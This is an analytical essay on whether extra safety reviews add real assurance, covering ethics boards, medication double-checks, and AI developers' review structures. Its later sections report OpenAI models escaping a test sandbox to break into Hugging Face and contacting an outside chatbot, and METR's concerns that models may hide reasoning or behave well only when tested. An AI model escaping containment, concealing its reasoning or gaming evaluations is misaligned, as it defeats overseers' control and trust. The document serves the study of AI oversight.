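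By contrast, most of the 13 local reviews of the nurses' study re-examined a protocol and answers that San Antonio had already approved. The later German committees mostly corrected consent documents that an earlier committee had read. Some of this work was useful, but little of it used new evidence.

Flynn and colleagues proposed dividing the work accordingly, with the central board judging the ethics of the study and approving the consent form, and each hospital checking its own staff's training, credentials and conflicts of interest. The same division could work for an AI model that goes into many products. A second committee would have evidence that the model's first reviewers never saw if it examined how nurses on a particular ward will use the model and what happens when it gives them a wrong answer.

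## Whether reviewers are independent and can stop a release

A second committee with fresh evidence adds little if its members are afraid to object or if managers can ignore them. Its members need some independence, a word that can mean several things. An outsider can break it down into four questions:

1. Who pays the reviewers and decides whether they get promoted?
2. Who chooses the evidence they see?
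3. Do they make up their minds before they hear anyone else's verdict?
4. Does their "no" stop the release?

Each answer affects a different part of the earlier arithmetic. Reviewers whose careers depend on the people launching the product may approve more unsafe releases, which raises their miss rate. If the product team picks the evidence, all the reviewers can miss the same problem. Reviewers who hear a colleague's verdict first are more likely to repeat that colleague's mistakes, so their errors are not independent. If managers can overrule a refusal, the company's miss rate is higher than its reviewers'.

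In the invented company, good reviewers refuse 80 of the 100 unsafe releases and approve the other 20. If managers overrule half of the refusals, another 40 go out. Then 60 of the 960 releases are unsafe, or 6.3%, compared with 2.2% if every refusal binds. The company could still truthfully say that all 960 had been through an internal review. (Real reviewers also refuse some safe releases. Overruling does less harm if managers can tell which refusals were mistaken.)

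### Commercial ethics boards

A reviewer, such as a commercial ethics board, can be independent in one of these ways but not in another. GAO calls a board independent if it isn't part of an institution that conducts or sponsors research. Its members don't have to judge their colleagues' work. But the company sponsoring a trial typically pays for the review, and it supplies the protocol and supporting documents.

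A refusal by one of these boards has some effect, because a trial that needs ethics approval can't start without it. But the sponsor can apply to a different board. In the undercover test, a real company would have needed only Coast's approval to start its trial.

According to GAO, these boards reviewed 25% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. They make up only 2% of American boards, according to Mad in America's *Investigation Spotlights Rise of For-Profit Ethics Boards in Research*. With about 2,300 boards in the country, that is fewer than 50. Their number has fallen, largely because of mergers, and two for-profit companies control the boards that do most of the independent drug reviews. If either company gave its boards a poor checklist for judging safety monitoring plans, the mistake could affect a large share of American drug trials.

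Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026), a brief from a philanthropy that campaigns for policy reform, argues that private equity ownership of review boards creates conflicts of interest that can affect reviews. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld made a similar argument in a 2020 article, but they thought no type of board was entirely free of such conflicts. Their alternative, according to Penn Medicine's summary of the article, was independent nonprofit boards that belong to neither research institutions nor investors.

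University boards also have a conflict of interest, since the university benefits when its researchers' projects go ahead. That may be one reason the outside committees in Plous and Herzog's experiment were harsher than the researchers' own committees. The experiment didn't include commercial boards.

The case against commercial boards therefore rests on their incentives, without a measured difference in how many faults they miss, and Marjorie Speers's experience points the other way. Federal agencies can't settle the question, since they haven't measured how well boards work and, as GAO found, they inspect few of them. One agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year, GAO reports, and at that rate it would need more than 500 years to visit every board once. (The FDA also inspects boards.)

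Lynch and Rosenfeld wanted to measure the quality of reviews directly rather than guess it from the type of board. Until someone does, knowing that a reviewer works outside the organization should change an outsider's estimate only a little.

### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. The group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Top management can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

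The advisory group therefore has no veto under the framework, and its members work for the company whose launches they assess. Their advice can still influence decisions, because an executive who rejects a written warning may have to explain that choice to the board if the model later causes harm. Reviewers who only advise may also speak more freely, because someone else decides whether to delay a launch.

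The board committee has more power. Jay Peters of The Verge reported in 2024 that OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. But the company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations, so the people the committee may need to overrule choose much of the information it receives.

### Who advises and who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, mentions a chief executive, a Responsible Scaling Officer, a board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. An outsider could easily mistake these for four layers of approval, but usually only the chief executive and the officer decide.

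Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on it. The chief executive and the officer then read the report and comments and make the final decision, including on any plans to develop or deploy models. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterward.

Both must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems already pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, also describes this approval as a commitment for special cases.

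Even then, the board and the trust would be approving a report on many models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Outsiders could therefore infer little from the number of approved Risk Reports about how many reviews any one release had passed.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties can conflict. The officer approves deployments, but also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and oversees its implementation. Anthropic has some safeguards against misuse of this position. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive it. At least 200 employees also get the full Risk Report, so many people could criticize a weak argument, though none of them can veto a release.

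Under the rules for outside assessors, such as the nonprofit METR, neither the organization nor the people doing the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The assessor's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. According to Anthropic, the trust has had the power since April 2026 to approve the choice of assessors and to request an outside review.

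These assessors can see nearly everything in the Risk Report, because Anthropic may remove only what the law or its legal rights require. But Anthropic wrote the report, so it won't include evidence that its staff never collected. The timing also limits what assessors can change, because the chief executive and the officer have usually made their decision by the time Anthropic sends them the report. The policy has Anthropic send it to assessors within a week of sending it to the board and trust. The assessors have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic doesn't have to follow their recommendations. Anthropic says it wants to move toward finishing the outside review before the board and trust consider the report.

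The rules a reviewer relies on to refuse a release can change too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor. One executive told TIME that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but a reviewer who wants a pause can no longer cite that pledge. Future changes to the policy need approval from the board, which must first consult the trust.

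### Google DeepMind and the trade-off

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so its role is more than advisory. But an outsider can't tell from its name who sits on it, who could overrule it, or whether its members write down their views before discussing a model.

The table applies the four questions to some of these reviewers.

| Reviewer | Money and career | Choice of evidence | Judges before hearing others? | Does a "no" bind? |
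|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial ethics board | Paid by the sponsor | Mostly the sponsor | Yes, if it is the first board | Yes, but the sponsor can try another board |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Leaders employed by OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI staff | Unclear | No, management can reject its advice |
| OpenAI's board committee | Members of the board | Briefings from management | Probably not | It can delay a release |
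| Anthropic's outside assessors | No financial interest in Anthropic | A report written by Anthropic | Usually not | No |

None of the four does well in every column, partly because independence and knowledge often conflict. An employee can read the logs and ask an engineer what went wrong, but will need that engineer's cooperation again. An outside assessor has less to lose from a blunt report but depends on the company for access. A mix of reviewers may therefore be more useful than several of the same kind, provided someone who can stop the release hears their objections.

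### The Deployment Safety Board

Even reviewers with all of these protections can't stop a release they never get to review. In the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, the court heard testimony about such a risk at OpenAI. Elon Musk had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission.

*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters) covers the sworn video deposition of OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, the company's internal safety review body. She said he wasn't telling the truth.

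The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, named that model in her own deposition and gave a similar account of what Altman had said. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also named it when he questioned an expert on nonprofit boards. McCauley linked the dispute to a launch in India, but that may have been a separate episode. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* says the model deployed in India was GPT-4, and lists that deployment among the red flags that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

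Accounts differ on whether the board then reviewed the model. TokenFeed, a site that summarizes technology news, says that Murati contacted Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and made sure the review took place. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Molo contended Altman had released the model without a safety review. Molo's version is weaker evidence because he put it to the expert as an assumption. The expert replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct, but he wasn't testifying about whether it had happened. TokenFeed is a weak source too, so the question remains open.

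Altman also testified, but news reports of his testimony don't seem to include a specific answer to Murati's claim. He may have misunderstood what the lawyers told him. Musk's side also had a reason to stress the episode. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility.

This disputed episode shows why a count of reviews wouldn't reveal how often releases avoid review, though one episode can't show how often that happens either, at OpenAI or anywhere else. If Murati got the model reviewed, the count would include that review with no trace of the dispute. If the model skipped the board, the count would be one lower, and outsiders couldn't tell without a list of the releases that should have been reviewed.

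The harm depends on which releases skip review. Suppose that 50 of the invented company's 1,000 candidate releases go out without review, and that half of those 50 are unsafe. Good reviewers check the other 950, of which 75 are unsafe, and miss 15 of those. Of the 940 releases that go out, 40 are unsafe, or 4.3%, almost twice the 2.2% with full review. The number of reviews falls by only 5%, from 1,000 to 950, which an outsider would probably attribute to a slower year.

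According to TokenFeed, Altman's statement was checked only because one executive thought to ask the lawyers. A less suspicious colleague might have taken the chief executive's word.

### Pauses that cost OpenAI time and money

There is also evidence that internal controls can constrain what a company does. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped afterward.

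OpenAI first halted all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which runs could resume. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the account on August 18. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

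Part of this followed from a written rule. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Because of that assessment, it required its strictest security for work on Astra, and a significant number of research jobs that the company wanted to run stayed paused until they met the new standard.

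OpenAI also changed what happens when its staff are unsure whether a danger is real. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't need to prove the danger is real before stopping the work.

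The response to the next serious case was slower. On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The 30-minute rule applies only to the most urgent alerts, and this one may not have been rated that urgent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, but those 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene.

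OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added two independent layers of network blocking. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to pause again.

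The dates of the September pause give some reason to doubt that these pauses were a public relations response to lawmakers, who were pressing AI companies to slow down. Condon reports that the decision came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI later said the pause began on September 20, five days before the disclosure. If that is right, bad publicity about the agents' behavior on those websites can't have caused the pause.

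The pauses are still weaker evidence about review before release. The July pause followed a break-in at another company, and the September one followed an alert about a model that had already reached the internet. Neither shows what OpenAI's management would do if the Safety Advisory Group objected to a profitable launch before anything had gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause.

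Even so, the pauses should count for more than a long list of approvals. A company whose safety staff had no influence would be unlikely to pause its largest training run. Neither a volume count nor a layer count would include these pauses.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or decide against a release if the evidence falls short.

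The review before staff use matters because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. During research, OpenAI keeps its models isolated from the internet. Once employees use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before then, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it. It also replays records of real programming work to see how the model behaves.

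The review before public release can then draw on new evidence. OpenAI looks back at the alerts the model set off while employees used it, and has outside testers examine its most capable models. Weeks of ordinary work might reveal a fault that no test covered.

The company still runs both reviews, and the Safety Advisory Group may not examine every decision. The board committee oversees the process. The new reviews therefore improve the evidence, but it is less clear that they change who makes the final decision.

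They would also have come too late for the July break-in. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and it escaped during a test, before any internal deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for an earlier check, in which developers would have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would produce a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but OpenAI described this as a goal it was still working toward.

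## When added reviews become ritual

After a serious failure, leaders want to show that they are doing something, and an extra check is easy to show. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this pressure in 2004 in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which discussed the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He warned that if nobody is sure what caused a problem, the right response is unclear too. AI companies are under the same pressure after an incident, and a review they add may do a lot of good or none.

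A review is ritual if no finding it could plausibly produce would change the decision. The decision includes any conditions on the release, so a committee that never refuses a product but regularly makes teams switch off risky features isn't performing a ritual. Plausible findings are limited to faults that a product of this kind might really have. Without that limit, almost no review would count as ritual, because almost any company would cancel a product that was certain to kill thousands of its customers.

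If a review is ritual, the reviewers approve the release whether or not the system is safe. Their approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk.

A review is ritual when it can't change the decision, however well it is done. Coast, the board that approved the invented surgical gel, did a bad job, but its review wasn't ritual. It needed more careful reviewers, and its members might well have voted differently if one of them had searched the FDA's database. A panel of experts could write an accurate and alarming report for managers who will launch regardless, and that review would be ritual unless the panel had some power over the launch.

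### Reassurance without evidence

Safety work can reassure people without giving them a good reason to feel reassured. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this "probative blindness" (something is probative if it helps to prove a point). They find it in everyday safety work and, with hindsight, in past accidents. They wanted to describe its features well enough that people could investigate how much their current safety activities prove.

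Probative blindness often comes with ritual, but either can occur alone. Coast's approval gave false assurance even though the review wasn't a ritual. A sign-off that everyone in a company treats as a formality is a ritual, but it doesn't mislead anyone who works there. It can still mislead a customer who sees it in a list of approvals.

*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written by specialists who look for weaknesses in security systems, takes a similar view of measures that only look protective. Such measures can be useful, but they become a problem when people don't recognize them as theater, or when they interfere with real security or replace it.

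In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report identified reliance on such documents as one of the main reasons for the loss. The inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who assume this will tend to treat a hazard as a gap in the paperwork.

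The MIT document uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. One accident can't show how common this is, because investigators read an aircraft's documents after it crashes and nobody goes back to read equally poor ones for aircraft that never crashed.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, offered a more general explanation in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). British schools, hospitals and universities were then facing more and more audits. Auditors usually can't judge surgery or teaching, so they check whether the organization has a system for controlling its quality. The organization then produces the records that auditors need to see. Everyone can end up more comfortable without knowing whether the surgery or teaching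 is any good. When something goes wrong, people tend to call for more auditing, so the failure seldom counts against auditing.

In his book, Power argues from examples and doesn't measure how often audits fail. Checking a system of control can also be sensible when there are too many cases to inspect one by one. But his argument explains why certification to a management standard such as ISO 42001 is better evidence that a company has a review process than that its products are safe.

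Ben Hutchinson's research on health and safety audits seems to support Power's view. According to a forum post by Bateman for the magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson found that audits were poor at detecting weak signals of disaster and were more a source of comfort. The post gives no numbers, so it adds only a little evidence.

### How a new layer can weaken the others

The earlier formulas for dependence assumed that adding a reviewer leaves the existing ones as good as they were. Sagan argued that this isn't true of people. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains two of Sagan's reasons: "social shirking", where each person expects someone else to do the work they leave undone, and overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take more risks. Sagan's third reason was that an added part can introduce a fault that defeats the whole system, as when a new guard secretly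 works for the attackers.

The damage from shirking depends on numbers nobody has. Sagan illustrated it with a single guard who is 75% effective, and assumed that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that milder assumptions lead to a very different answer. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's.

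| Guards | Each extra guard takes 15 points off everyone | Each extra guard leaves everyone 85% as effective | Each extra guard leaves everyone 95% as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

If reviewers shirked as much as Sagan's guards, the invented company would release 25 of its 100 unsafe products with one reviewer and 44 with five. The chance that an approved release is unsafe would rise from 2.7% to 4.7%. With the mildest shirking in the table, five reviewers would lower that chance to about 0.1%.

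Bunn thought Sagan's assumption was too harsh, because experienced organizations around the world use large guard forces. That is a weak argument, since organizations would also use large guard forces for show. His better argument is that people can be braver when they aren't alone. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. More colleagues might persuade them to stay. Similarly, a reviewer who is afraid to object alone may speak up if another committee is likely to object too.

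Bunn also added fatigue to Sagan's list of dangers, because guards get tired if a site puts more of them on duty by making the existing ones work longer hours. Reviewers have the same problem if a company adds reviews without adding staff. If a case that used to get a week of one person's time now needs five reviews, each review gets a day, and some of that day goes into reading the other reviewers' documents and writing another one.

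Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a guard force to test Sagan's three mechanisms. Security fell when new guards brought a risk of infiltration. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration worse. Overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the system more fragile. Ghaffarzadegan assumed the strength of each effect, so the simulation can show that Sagan's argument is internally consistent but not that real guards behave this way.

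Infiltration applies less to reviews than the other dangers do, because one corrupt reviewer can't get an unsafe product through alone if every reviewer must approve the release. An extra review is therefore probably more likely to waste time than to make a product more dangerous, unless it makes the other reviewers less careful.

Downer gives an example of how an added part can do more harm than good. He imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. A flight is safe if no engine explodes and at least one keeps running. With two engines, the chance of a safe flight is 0.99² − 0.09², or 97.2%. With four, it is 0.99⁴ − 0.09⁴, or 96.1%. The extra engines make it less likely that all of them fail, but more likely that one explodes. Boeing made the same kind of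 argument, with very different probabilities, for giving its 777 only two engines.

A review can do something similar if its mistaken approval makes other people more trusting, as the fake company's federal assurance did in the undercover test.

### When people trust the backup

Confidence in backups can also change how people treat warnings. In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean. According to Downer, the aviation industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as a faulty instrument. Nobody had thought of volcanic ash, which clogged all four engines at once. The engines restarted after the aircraft dropped out of the ash cloud, and it landed safely in Jakarta.

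NASA had similar confidence before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. It knew that the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, were a problem. But each O-ring had a second one behind it, and no failure had ever breached both. Downer suggests that overconfidence in the backup might partly explain the decision to launch, though that is only one explanation of a much-studied disaster.

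Managers may disbelieve an employee who raises an alarm about a product that five committees have approved, because they think one person is more likely to be mistaken than five committees. That reasoning is wrong if the committees all read the same test report.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to confirm the patient, drug and dose before giving certain high-risk medicines. A classic study, summarized in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, so the second nurse prevented about one error for every 1,160 medicines. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

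The errors fell by 29% in relative terms, so 71% of those expected with a single check still occurred. That is worse than the 60% that a good second reviewer would miss at the nuclear handbook's high level of dependence. The 71% also includes any errors that occurred because the first nurse was less careful, counting on the second.

A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. Most of the studies that compared the two hadn't defined independent double-checking or investigated how closely nurses followed it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as evidence that double-checking, as nurses practice it, doesn't work. The more cautious interpretation seems right, because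 a lack of good evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none.

The intensive care study found that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%. Only 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions had omitted doses. The 30% figure is close to the classic study's 29%, but the two studies measured different errors. Double-checking may also look more effective than it is if staff skip it on their busiest shifts, when mistakes are more likely.

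In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched teams treat a simulated child in an emergency. They observed 29 errors that the double-check could still have stopped, and it stopped none of them. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. The 29 errors don't establish a 100% miss rate, since errors that the check did stop may not have been counted among them. But the study shows that two people can check a mistake and confirm it, even when neither has a reason to let it pass.

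In a training exercise called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff prepared an opioid in a room with eight planted hazards, and the median participant caught or avoided six. But the median participant completed only one of the seven items in the double-check. Checking the dose was the most commonly completed item, at 48%, and every other item was below 30%.

People may skip most of the check because they don't think it is needed. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists low perceived risk among the main barriers, along with interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive, which was the problem in the hospital study by Westbrook and colleagues.

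Double-checking an injection usually doesn't meet the test for ritual, because a nurse who spots a wrong dose will stop the injection. It comes close to ritual when the second nurse signs without looking, since that check can't catch a wrong dose. Hospitals can record both kinds of check with the same two signatures.

### Consent forms that changed without improving

A review can also change things without making them better. In the 1970s, Gray and colleagues surveyed 61 American institutions, interviewing more than 2,000 researchers and over 800 ethics committee members. According to the National Academies, average scores for readability and completeness didn't differ significantly between the original consent forms and the versions modified in review.

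The committees' findings did change the documents, so the reviews weren't a ritual in the strict sense. But the changes didn't measurably improve the two qualities one would most expect them to. This is a problem for anyone who treats changes as proof that reviewers are doing something useful.

This doesn't show that the work was useless. The average could stay the same even if some forms got much better and others got worse. A committee might replace "this drug may help you" with "this drug is unlikely to help you", which matters a great deal to a patient but barely changes the readability score. It might not change a completeness score either, if that score only records whether the form mentions benefits. Finding no significant difference also doesn't rule out a small one.

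Fourteen percent of the committees modified every study they reviewed, while 22% modified no more than a third. If a committee modifies every study, outsiders learn as little about a particular study from its modification as they would from an approval by a committee that approves everything. The committee that modifies everything may work hard on each study, or it may always make trivial changes.

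Committees also had a reason to ask for less, because those that often requested changes or more information tended to be less popular with the people surveyed. An AI company's reviewers could face the same disapproval from colleagues who want to launch.

### What a review can do without refusing anything

Defenders of internal review can reply that much of its value comes before the reviewers meet, and so wouldn't appear in a refusal rate. Engineers who know a committee will question them may test a product more carefully, fix what they find, or drop a bad idea without submitting it.

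Suppose that the prospect of review leads product teams at the invented company to fix 60 of the 100 unsafe releases beforehand. The reviewers then approve all 1,000 releases, including the 40 that are still unsafe. The share of unsafe releases has still fallen from 10% to 4%. The committee looks worthless if judged by its miss rate, but abolishing it could lead to another 60 unsafe releases.

A review can plausibly deter teams from submitting poorly prepared work, but this depends on their believing that the committee might say no. If they learn that it always approves, they have less reason to prepare, though someone may still think of a problem while filling in the form. The review can therefore become a ritual without anyone changing the rules.

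Reviewers can also supply knowledge that a team lacks. In the opioid exercise, physicians were better at spotting documented allergies, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and choosing the right syringe. A nurse checking a physician's work would probably add more than a second physician would.

Researchers in the 1970s seem to have valued this kind of help. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, 69% of biomedical researchers and 55% of behavioral and social scientists agreed that review had improved research quality at their institution at least to some extent. Committee members were more positive, as one would expect of people rating their own work. But 43% of the biomedical researchers and 49% of the behavioral and social scientists said that committees made judgments they weren't qualified to make. The same committee could have improved some research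 and also overstepped its expertise, and the survey recorded opinions about quality rather than measuring it.

A written record is useful even if the review fails. Coast's minutes recorded why its members approved the invented gel, so investigators could quote them to Congress, and Coast later closed. Without minutes, it would have been much harder to show what the seven members had overlooked. Employees might also be more careful if they know that others may read their reasons later.

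These benefits are good reasons to keep a review, but outsiders can't infer them just from knowing that it took place. The invented company could still have reported 1,000 reviews and no refusals even if its teams had fixed none of those 60 products.

### Signs that a review is more than ritual

An added review, like a repeated ethics review, is more likely to matter if it answers a new question or uses new evidence. A committee that only confirms that colleagues followed the earlier process may help with record-keeping, but it will rarely find a new danger.

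Evidence from a separate source is especially valuable. Downer describes US Navy navigators who work out a ship's position from satellite data and again from its bearing to landmarks. If the two agree, the navigators can be fairly confident, because a satellite fault wouldn't affect the bearings. OpenAI's alerts from staff use can similarly back up its test results. Two sources may still share a weakness, for instance if both cover only English conversations.

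Someone should also be responsible for the result of a review. In the 1970s survey, about half of the committees assigned proposals to individual members for intensive review. A member assigned a proposal can't assume that a colleague has read the difficult appendix. When several committees review a product, a named person should likewise be responsible for each serious risk. If five people sign off on the whole product, each may have thought that someone else was looking at the risk of self-harm.

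It helps if the owner has to record any remaining doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a safety case usually makes a yes-or-no claim, such as that a deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk, without saying how confident anyone should be in it. The paper proposes expressing that confidence as a probability, partly so that developers can see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. A second committee could then start with the weakest part of the argument. But stating a probability can also become a ritual if nobody would act differently at 70% than at 95%.

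Recorded changes are stronger evidence if they alter what the product does. A new approval step before an AI agent can send an email counts for more than ten corrections to its documentation. The record should also give the reason for a change, because product teams can leave an obvious flaw in a draft for the reviewers to find.

Occasional refusals or delays show that the reviewers can stop a release. A safety device that nobody uses can be broken for a long time before anyone notices. In 1995, American regulators criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control for this reason. The spare of its two sliding parts did so little that it could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster. A committee that hasn't refused or delayed anything for years may likewise have lost its power without anyone noticing.

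One refusal doesn't prove much if it concerned a minor product that nobody was eager to launch. A delay to a flagship release is more convincing, because the company gave up something it wanted. Setting a target for refusals would make them poor evidence, since reviewers could meet it by turning down a few harmless products each year.

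## What outside reviewers found after Anthropic's internal reviews

Outsiders rarely get to read internal reviews, but Anthropic is a partial exception. Since 2025 it has published long arguments about how much risk its models pose, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published its opinion of several of these arguments. Readers can therefore see what an outside reviewer still found wrong with Anthropic's case for safety.

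### Two reviews of one argument

The first of these arguments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model (one with aims its developers didn't intend) takes by itself and that help bring about a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of a future model.

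Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger then reviewed the argument internally for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and METR reviewed it from outside. Both groups could read the passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and the company asked them whether the cuts were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

The models were already in use, so neither group could approve or block a release. They judged whether a written argument was sound. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a fault in one of these reports doesn't mean the model was dangerous.

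### The first round, October 2025

According to Bowman and colleagues, both groups of reviewers endorsed Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. Bowman and colleagues don't specify in their summary which doubts the two groups shared.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, none serious enough to change the conclusion. An earlier version had listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had been removed, many because Anthropic had revised its report.

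Anthropic's argument rested on three general claims: that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two.

METR's main worry was about the chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a hidden motive would have to plan how to hide it, and that this plan would appear in the notes. METR replied that the model might leave such thoughts out by habit, without any plan, especially if training had penalized it for writing them down. It might also learn to recognize safety tests without writing that down, and behave well only during them. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because Opus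 4's abilities were so limited.

METR's most useful contribution was a follow-up question about Anthropic's training. It had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

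Nobody could have found that mistake by reading the report more carefully. METR doesn't say whether the internal team had accepted the first answer, so it's unclear whether the internal review missed the mistake. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercise also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, to make their written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, says Anthropic later admitted that the models' private reasoning had repeatedly leaked to the system that scores answers during training. The company fixed these leaks one at a time and kept finding more.

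### Claude Opus 4.6, March and May 2026

Anthropic wrote a second sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which it planned to publish shortly after the model's launch. In its March 2026 review, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's tests for misalignment had missed some mild misbehavior, so they might have missed more, and the model might have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested.

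METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers reading the same argument before the release wouldn't have had that evidence, so they would have had less reason to accept it.

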